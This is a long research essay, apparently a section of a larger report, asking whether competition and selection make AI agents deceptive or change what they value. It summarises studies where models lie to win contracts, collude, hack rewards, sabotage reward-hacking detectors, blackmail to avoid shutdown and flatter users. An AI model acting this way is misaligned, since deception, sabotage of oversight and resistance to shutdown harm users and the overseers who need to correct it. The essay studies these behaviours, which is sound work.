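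Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, from 38% to 67%. The rise is not statistically significant with only ten runs and a correction for the study's twelve comparisons (p = 0.117), but it is too large to ignore. The model may tend to add advice to work carefully whenever it rewrites a prompt. If so, rewriting alone could explain about half of the improvement in the market with fines, where accuracy ended 27 points above the neutral version. In the token market, accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral version, and selection would have had to overcome the same tendency, which would make that result more impressive.

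No agent in the token market gained or lost money by being accurate, but accuracy fell because agents that wrote less also skipped the working that would have led them to the right answer. Across the 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral version, so it comes from the model and not from the market. Biologists call these correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

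Lande's model of runaway selection depends on the same effect. The arithmetic agents had no tastes and did not choose one another, since a fixed rule set their earnings. But their market shows that one prompt can carry two traits, and that a trait with no effect on earnings can change greatly within 25 rounds. A market that rewarded boastful listings might change how the same agents buy in this way.

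A taste could also spread by chance. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. If the prompt of one of those founders had included an irrelevant preference, that run's whole population could have inherited it.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In the arithmetic market, the population adapted without any agent changing its prompt. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead let agents revise their own instructions after competing for a contract. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, each with a client and two bidders. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can honestly offer to meet both requirements, so both have a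 reason to lie.

Each bidder knows its own true price and schedule, but the client sees only what the bidders say. An auditor later compares their statements with the truth. One of the two bidders goes through a round of "self-evolution", in which it reviews a five-turn session, considers why it won or lost, and rewrites its strategy.

Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The table shows the ranges across models when the instructions didn't mention deception.

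| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2% to 10% | 20% to 48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84% to 94% | 90% to 98% |
| Bidder's turns that contained a falsehood | 36% to 64% | 48% to 78% |
| False claims per session | 3.0 to 3.6 | 3.4 to 3.9 |

From these results, Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, a rare alternative does worse and dies out. Showing this for deception would require a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers, and a process by which more successful strategies are copied more often. This experiment had only two bidders, one of which revised its strategy once, so it can't show whether honest newcomers would die out or whether the revised strategy would last.

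The word "emerges" is also too strong, because most sessions contained a lie before any agent had revised anything. Rewriting raised the share of deceptive sessions by 4 to 8 percentage points and had a larger effect on how much of the conversation was false.

The figures from before the rewriting are identical to the results for sessions in which each bidder speaks once. In such sessions, the share of sessions with a falsehood should equal the share of turns with one, but for Qwen3-Max they are 88% and 52%. The two bidders' win rates also add up to at most 12%, although the client was told to name one of them as the winner. The sharp rise in contracts won is therefore hard to interpret.

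GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, so any blind spot it had could have affected who won and which statements counted as lies. Two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice in 96% of cases and closely matched the auditor's judgments, which makes the counts of falsehoods more credible. A bigger limitation is that the client couldn't check anything and the game ended as soon as it chose. A real client would discover on day 15 that there was no shop, and might tell others.

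Ying and colleagues also tried steering the revision by telling some agents to win by being the best option and not to lie, and others to win at all costs. These tests used three models and ten scenarios. Gemini won every contract when advised to be honest, and Kimi-K2 won 90% when advised to deceive, so deception was not clearly the better strategy.

However, about 40% of the "honest" agents' turns still contained falsehoods, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised their strategies without guidance. Ying and colleagues define this measure as a count of false claims, yet they interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. The agents' instructions were also contradictory, because the standing prompt in these tests allowed them to misrepresent themselves. When they reviewed their strategies,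 Qwen decided to stop deceiving 90% of the time, while Kimi did so only 60% of the time and chose deception 30% of the time.

Strategies developed under the advice to deceive also worked better in new scenarios. After that advice, Gemini and Qwen won all the contracts in nine scenarios they hadn't practiced, while Qwen won 67% after the advice to be honest. This makes sense if only a false promise can fit any client's request. Success in new scenarios would matter for selection, since a strategy that works everywhere has more chances to be copied. But the client in this test, again, never found out what it had bought.

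### When imitation tips a group

Whether a winning strategy spreads can depend on how many agents already use it. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had eight agents decide in each of three rounds whether to collude. All of them could see what the others had done and earned. In one version, each colluder's money grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% if fewer did. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had.

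With these payoffs, colluding is worthwhile on average if it is more likely to succeed than fail. When success takes four of the eight agents, an agent should therefore collude if each of the other seven has at least a 36% chance of colluding. If success takes six, this threshold rises to 64%. Collusion should spread to everyone above the threshold and fade below it.

The agents roughly followed this pattern. When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, early successes led more agents to collude in later rounds. When it needed six or eight, early failures led fewer to do so. With a threshold of four, training the model (Qwen3-8B) against collusion lowered the collusion rate from 77% to 57% with one method and to 36% with another, but the rate rose again as the game went on. Han and colleagues did not change the model's weights during the game, so the agents were reacting to a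 shared history in their prompts. The game also lasted only three rounds, which is too few to show where a group would settle.

Some displays may have a similar tipping point. A new badge is worth little to a seller until enough buyers recognize it, so a useless badge could disappear at first and take over a market later without becoming any more useful.

### Selection among models

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and whether it should act selfishly or for the good of the group. Users could copy one another's choices. Each model had written hundreds of strategies in advance, first in plain language and then as code, and these strategies played the games.

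Users copied better-paid peers only slightly more often than others. On a scale where the lowest possible payoff is 0 and the highest is 1, a user who met a peer earning 0.1 more switched to that peer's setup 52.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a peer earning 0.1 less. Over 2,000 generations, this small difference was enough to reshape the population. The results depended heavily on how many users played each game together:

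| | Users choosing the group's good, groups of 4 | Users choosing the group's good, groups of 64 | Group welfare, groups of 4 | Group welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. Group size matters in the shared-fund game partly because the game doubles every contribution and divides it equally among the group. A user who pays in 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperative users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. The gap between small and large groups remained whether copying was more or less sensitive to payoffs.

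In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that cooperation did better in larger populations, which at first seems to be the opposite result. They had five models play a game in groups of six. Each player had 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. An equal share of the 120 was 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

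Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid exactly its share. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Suppose one player does this at a table where the other five pay 20 each, and the chance of disaster is 90%. The pool reaches 118, 2 short of the target, so the others keep an average of 2 units each and the defector an average of 2.2. If the defector had paid 2 in the last round, all six would have kept 20. Defecting therefore leaves it much worse off on average than paying would have, but still better off than the others at its table.

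Huynh and colleagues measured what the models earned in different combinations and then calculated which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen did best, because agents could compare its earnings only with those of players it had harmed. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk, and it overtook Qwen in populations as small as seven or eight. At low risk, Qwen did best in both the population of six and the population of 30.

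One of the two studies kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups that played together, while the other kept the groups at six and enlarged the population that agents could copy from. In both, cooperation did best when the population contained many small groups and agents could copy from outside their own group. The contests for a fixed prize fit the same pattern, since overspending spread only when two rivals copied each other.

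These results concern cooperation, but display can create the same conflict, because each seller may gain from a display that leaves sellers as a group worse off. The results suggest that wasteful display would spread most easily where a few sellers compete for the same customers and copy only one another. However, no agent in Huynh and colleagues' study copied another, and the winners changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left a model out of the comparison.

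Copying doesn't always favor selfishness, even without such groups. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbors in a network. Successive generations copied and altered their prompts, which were in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation lasted through 100 generations in all three languages, though its stability depended on the language and the shape of the network.

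### Choosers without inherited tastes

None of the agents described so far passed on a taste for a display, but one simulation included courtship. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed eight "providers" and eight "choosers" in a small grid world, where providers could propose reproduction and choosers could accept or refuse. Both groups spent food and tokens on reproduction, and choosers spent about twice as much. These agents never attacked one another, whereas agents in a harsher world without courtship made 76 attacks.

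The simulation was too small to test runaway selection. Pasichnyk ran it once, for 40 turns, and the agents produced three offspring. The offspring inherited numbers for traits such as strength and charisma, but no preferences. All the choosers also ran on the same model, so selection had little inherited variation in taste to act on.

### Status goods in a simulated city

Cross and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, came closest to observing tastes change. They gave 50 agents the names, jobs and childhood memories of people living in Los Angeles. The agents traded food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in five rounds a day for five simulated days. An agent that bought no food was told it was starving. Some goods were practical and cheap, and others were status goods such as a Rolex watch or a Chanel handbag.

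In half of the comparison, the agents also went on a first date each evening. Each agent read a description of something its partner was wearing, drawn from what the partner owned, and the two then talked for 80 turns. They discussed fashion on 86% of the dates, and mentioned a specific item on about half of them. Each agent stored the conversation and its own reflections in memory, which influenced what it bought the next day. In the other half, agents only traded. Averaged over ten runs, status goods made up these shares of what the agents tried to buy and bought:

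| | Share of bids | Share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 12% | 21% |
| Real brands, dates | 31% | 35% |
| Real brands, dates, prices not allowed to rise | 45% | 48% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 19% | 18% |
| Invented brands, dates | 33% | 29% |

The model behind the agents, Google's Gemma-3-27B, already associated Chanel and Rolex with prestige, so Cross and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented brands, such as a "Serrurier Juliette Handbag". Dates raised demand for these too, which shows that a new brand can gain prestige and that the agents weren't just recalling which famous brands people admire. However, the invented goods had similar prices and advertising to the real ones, and a French-sounding name on an expensive handbag strongly suggests luxury. The agents may therefore have recognized the new brands as luxuries before anyone wore them.

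### Price or imitation

Prices of some status goods rose steeply once agents started dating. In one run, the price of a Beanie Baby, a cheap stuffed toy, went from $9 to $200. Demand for a collectible doll called Labubu rose by about 1.45% for every 1% increase in its price. Economists call this kind of product a Veblen good, after Thorstein Veblen, who described how rich people display their wealth by wasting it.

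This pattern has two possible explanations. A high price may make an item more attractive because owning it is better proof of wealth. Or agents may want what they have seen others wear, and competition for a limited supply may raise the price. Market data alone can't distinguish these explanations, since price and demand rise together in both.

To separate the effect of imitation from that of rising prices, the researchers kept the dates and capped all prices at their starting level. If rising prices had been attracting buyers, demand should have fallen. Instead, the status goods' share of purchases rose from 35% to 48%. This points to imitation as the cause, with rising prices having reduced demand because fewer agents could afford the goods.

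The control didn't remove the costly signal altogether, contrary to what Cross and colleagues argue. A Chanel handbag at its starting price was still far more expensive than ordinary goods, so wearing one could still show that its owner was rich. The control rules out *rising* prices as the cause of demand, but doesn't show that agents were indifferent to expense. A stronger test would make a random cheap item, such as a plain gray scarf, common among the agents' dates and measure whether demand for it rose as much.

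In another version, agents chose a color for their social media banner, a choice with no price. Dates shifted the Los Angeles agents toward green and away from violet. Agents playing people from Kerala, in India, already chose green more than 70% of the time, and dates increased that share. Dates also made agents more likely to share political outrage online (from 29% to 42% of the time) and to make a large public donation (from 26% to 35%). Imitation can therefore occur without an expensive object, but it seems to build on preferences the model already has.

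New tastes didn't always replace old ones. On the sixth day of an extended run, the researchers added "influencer" agents that dismissed luxury brands as inauthentic and praised either streetwear or vintage goods. Demand for the praised items jumped. In one run, a vintage film camera drew 54 bids on day ten and sold for more than $3,000. But the Chanel handbag kept selling for at least $2,000, perhaps because the agents still remembered dates on which someone had admired it.

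### Whose tastes changed, and where

Like the young yam growers in Boyd and Richerson's model, these agents could learn what to admire from one another. But the simulation left out the part of the runaway process in which taste determines who succeeds. The researchers chose the pairs, so no agent could choose a better-dressed partner, and owning a Rolex didn't get an agent more dates or imitators. Agents also couldn't invent a grander display than buying the goods on sale.

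The agents' purchases are also indirect evidence of taste. An agent that bought a handbag after a date may have come to like such bags by seeing what others own, or it may have wanted to impress the next partner. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting agents see what others wear while hiding each agent's own purchases from the others. If the agents still bought more status goods, a wish to impress would be a less likely explanation.

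The agents were also role-playing humans. Before each decision, they considered what kind of person they were and what such a person would do. An agent with a Los Angeles persona and a date that evening might care about clothes because the people in its training data often do. Cross and colleagues designed the simulation to study human status-seeking, and it gives little reason to think that an AI agent buying office supplies for a company would start to prefer elegant ones.

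Finally, the dates changed only the agents' memories, not the model's weights. The new preferences could spread to other agents if developers copied memories along with successful agents, as they might with an assistant that has learned its job well. But erasing the memories of the dates should restore an agent's original tastes. Cross and colleagues could test this by erasing them on the sixth day and reopening the market.

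## Whether competition changes what a model values or only what it says

In Cross and colleagues' simulated city, only the agents' memories changed, whereas training changes the model itself. If a company trains its AI seller on the listings that sold best, the model may write more exciting listings and otherwise stay the same. It may instead start misleading people in other settings, or come to value display itself and favor impressive writing wherever it appears.

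Researchers look for changes in a model's values by testing it in situations unlike its training, removing the reward to see whether the behavior continues, and measuring its internal activity. Each method leaves room for doubt. A model that behaves badly in an unrelated conversation may be playing a character, and behavior that continues without the reward may be a habit. An internal measurement can show that a model processes text differently after training, but it can't show what the model values.

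### Models trained to persuade

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to display. It used historical trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another played the juror. The prosecutor was trained for 100 steps with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror moved toward conviction.

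Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B moved a juror from a 10% probability of conviction to 59%. After training, it moved the juror from 10% to 96%, but it also invented more than six facts per trial, up from about one. The habit carried over to two tasks the models hadn't trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice. Both tasks still called for persuasion, so the result doesn't show that the models had come to want to persuade people.

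Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize their own claims as false. They showed a model claims it had invented and asked whether each was true, either outside the trial or during it, when a judge demanded a truthful answer. As training went on, the invented claims became easier to recognize, but the models became worse at recognizing them. They made more mistakes while still playing the prosecutor than they did outside the trial.

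Part of the rise in false claims therefore seems to come from worse judgment rather than a greater willingness to lie. A model trained to win over a court might also stand by its claims for strategic reasons, but this explains the errors outside the trial less well. Worse judgment can't be the whole explanation, because training the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest.

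### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that narrow training can change a model broadly comes from training on insecure code, not on selling. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave a user insecure code without saying so. When asked about unrelated subjects, the resulting model sometimes expressed a wish to harm or dominate people. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had fixed in advance.

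Whether training on insecure code made the model misaligned depended on the code's apparent purpose. When the users in the examples said they needed it for a computer security class, the model didn't become misaligned. Training a model to boast might likewise have different effects depending on whether the boasts appear in a game where everyone expects them or in a listing meant to fool a customer.

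Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in all four model families tested, including two open models that also had more than 200 billion parameters. Small models may therefore be a poor guide to whether competitive training changes the values of large ones.

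Misalignment also appeared late in training. Where it did, models had already learned an average of 93% of the task, so stopping early usually prevented it. Competing companies may have a reason to keep training, because a seller that is good enough at writing listings can still lose to a rival trained longer for a slightly higher win rate.

El and Zou also use the term "emergent misalignment", but they mean misleading messages of the kinds their models had trained on, not a broad change of this sort.

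### Learning to cheat

Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, can happen in ordinary training. It also resembles empty display, since a program that passes its tests without working earns a high score but does nothing useful.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training that allowed such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

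One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. As with the security class, the training seems to have done less damage when cheating no longer implied bad character.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with the open model Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. A model could get past the tests by ending the program before any of them ran. Models that learned to cheat scored higher for misalignment on several measures, including whether they would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so it may not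 work everywhere.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. The model's stated opinion was therefore a poor guide to how later training would change it, and asking an AI seller whether it cares about impressive listings may reveal just as little.

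Other experiments found narrower effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every problem when their prompt contained an extra sentence about passing the test, but almost stopped when the researchers removed that sentence. A seller trained to boast might likewise stop once its prompt no longer mentioned sales, which would make its boasting a tactic or a habit tied to one setting.

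### Changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, which people can often match to a recognizable subject or style. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after they trained it on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair.

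The researchers found that one feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in the retrained models, misalignment fell. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the feature changes the behavior. The results suggest that bad advice pushed GPT-4o toward a type of character it had already learned from human writing.

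After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. The change in values may therefore not be lasting, but a model this easy to change could also become misaligned again under new competitive training.

If boasting works the same way, sellers trained on winning listings might start to act like con artists or flashy salesmen in other conversations. Researchers could check whether such training strengthens a feature for salesmanship, and whether that feature stays active when there is nothing to sell. Some overlap between settings seems likely. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow training changed a model's internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, although the resulting misalignment was uneven.

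Internal measurements are becoming more important because models can increasingly reason without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Agents that drift without retraining

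A model's behavior can also move away from its training while its weights stay the same. Han and colleagues call this the Alignment Tipping Process, and their collusion game was one test of it. In another, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, for a penalty of 0.2 points, or with a programming tool, for a penalty of 0.7. They first solved up to five easy problems, keeping a record of the results, and then were given a hard one. Some of the models had been further trained to use the tool, either on pairs of better and worse answers or with rewards.

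| Model | Tool use on hard problems, with no easy problems first | Tool use after five easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems, with no easy problems first | Accuracy after five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 47% | 33% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on pairs of answers | 59% | 29% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with rewards | 57% | 17% | 59% | 45% |

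The agents had learned to reason without the tool, which was the better choice on easy problems. A right answer there earned 1.2 points, leaving a net gain of 1.0 with reasoning alone and 0.5 with the tool. On hard problems, a right answer earned 5 points, so using the tool was better if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The extra training gave little protection, and the models that had received it ended up less accurate than the one that hadn't.

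This is a change of tactics, because the agents were still trying to earn points. The new behavior also depended on the record in their prompts, so deleting the record should restore the old behavior. The same is true of the collusion game. In one run that Han and colleagues traced in detail, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, after seeing that collusion had been rewarded. But colluding in that run meant sharing information instead of withholding it, which hardly violates anyone's values.

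Results were more encouraging in a third test, in which groups of agents bargained over a number, such as a nighttime noise limit, with some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. Untrained agents increasingly moved the number the wrong way for their side, whereas agents trained to follow their roles mostly kept to them through all six rounds. That training used the same kind of bargaining, so the result shows that training can hold when it closely matches the situation.

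### Character training that stays narrow

Training meant to give a model good values may not generalize far. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

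Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics cut the rate of misbehavior in the test to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate, automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

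Teaching a model how to think about such problems worked better. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data when they trained the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But models trained this way still answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

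If thousands of examples of good conduct mostly affect situations like the examples, thousands of winning listings may affect how a model writes listings and little else, which is partly reassuring about display. But honesty can be just as narrow. A model that learned to be honest with customers in a chat may not be as honest when it bids against other agents, where its conduct would then depend more on what the market rewards.

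Competitive training may also generalize further than training on plain examples. El and Zou trained their models on each winning message and the reasoning that preceded it. If the goal in that reasoning is to dazzle the customer, a model may learn that motive along with the style, much as Claude learned more from examples that included ethical reasoning. El and Zou didn't test whether this happens.

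Competition's effect on a model's values may depend on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. If two companies trained their AI sellers on the same winning listings, one seller could therefore learn only a sales tactic while the other's values changed.

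### Judges that prefer AI writing

Small changes to a model's values in each round of training could accumulate if a model that copies a display also acquires the preference for it. Runaway selection requires this link between display and preference. Language models may have it, since the same weights produce both a model's writing and its judgments of writing.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, had language models choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently favored the items that AI had described, generally more strongly than a small group of human judges did. This gap suggests that better writing can't fully explain the models' preference.

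A runaway would be even easier if each model favored its own style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The better the researchers trained a model to recognize its own writing, the more it favored that writing. Some of this favoritism is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used problems with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But models also tended to favor their own wrong answers.

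Such a preference can affect who gets chosen. In *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who used the evaluating model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Applicants would therefore improve their chances by using the employer's model, and each one who did so would make its style more common.

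### Preferences that pass through data

A preference can also spread between models through text that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. This "student" then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, students trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time.

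The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. Showing the student the numbers in its prompt, without training on them, didn't pass on the preference.

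This could create the link that runaway selection requires. A company that fine-tunes its seller on a successful rival's listings might give it the rival's tastes as well as its style, provided both sellers use the same base model. Removing boasts from the listings might not prevent this. If the company only pasted the listings into its seller's prompt, the seller would probably copy just the style.

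### A closed loop

Suppose the agents that write listings also choose among them. Ten percent write ornate listings and, when buying, pick an ornate listing over a plain one 80% of the time. The rest write plain listings and have no preference. In each round, every buyer compares two random sellers, and each sale produces one copy of the winning seller, with the same writing style and buying preference.

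If p is the share of ornate agents, a buyer who sees one listing of each kind picks the ornate one with probability 0.5 + 0.3p. The share in the next round is then

p + 0.6p²(1 − p)

The ornate agents' advantage grows as they become more common, because they are also each other's customers. Their share rises from 10% to 19% after ten rounds and to 94% after 24. If the proportion of buyers favoring ornate listings stayed at one in ten, the share would reach only about 31% after 24 rounds. The ornate listings in this example are no more accurate, and liking them doesn't help a buyer. If buyers who chose badly lost money and were therefore copied less, the process could slow or reverse.

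If every agent ran on identical weights and prompts, there would be no differences between them for selection to act on. The loop could still run through training if, for example, a developer repeatedly had a model write several listings, had the same model pick the best one, and trained it on the winner. Each round would change both the writer and the judge, because they are the same model.

Researchers have run short versions of this loop for ordinary answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a version of Llama 2 grade its own answers and learn from the grades. After two rounds of this training, its average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Its grades also came to agree slightly more often with people's, so the longer answers may have been partly better and partly padded. Two rounds are too few to show whether the trend would level off.

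No published experiment seems to have run such a loop over many generations in a market where agents both write listings and choose among them. Researchers could keep a copy of the original model as a second judge. If later versions preferred listings that the original model and human buyers found worse, while the programs behind the listings stayed the same, the population's preferences would have changed along with its listings.

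## What deployed systems show

Companies already choose and train AI models partly based on people's votes, so some of what experimenters have simulated is happening in ordinary use. These cases involve real people making choices and real money, but the effect of competition is hard to isolate because several things usually change at once and nobody runs the same market without competition for comparison.

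### Rankings by popular vote

On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the site.

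As with embryo selection, picking the best of 27 versions helps more when their scores vary more. Scores vary partly by luck, since each depends on a limited number of votes. When Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Scores also vary because voters like some versions better. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though luck could account for part of that gap.

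The site's operator, Arena, replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. It calculated that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this bonus disappears as new votes come in. It also criticized Singh and colleagues' simulation because the size of the gain depends on how much they assumed versions vary. The paper gives that gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, so the simulation is a poor guide to the real advantage.

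Arena's answer about luck is convincing, but new votes don't remove real differences in appeal. If voters like warm, neatly formatted answers, a company that tests 27 versions can find the one that suits them best, and its high score will last. Arena considers it good that the site helps companies find their best models, which is true to the extent that voters reward quality. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response ignored the incentive to test dozens of versions and publish only the winner. Arena has since promised to mark some heavily tested models' scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive, which corrects for luck but not for voters' tastes.

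In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on user votes, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the leaderboard may have used a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI output, describes Maverick answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis, without giving the time. Surge AI also checked 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

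Surge AI disagreed with the votes about as often as it would have disagreed with coin tosses, so by its standards the votes contained almost no information about which answer was better. But disagreement would also be common if many of the pairs were close, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. Checking past votes also can't separate the effect of style from that of content. To do that, researchers would have to show voters the same answer with and without the formatting.

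Success on the site can also help a company improve its later scores. Arena shows the best models more often, and their makers can collect visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. They fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. The result does suggest that a model can adapt to one audience without improving much elsewhere.

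### An update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT‑4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and released the update because of the users' response. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company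 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

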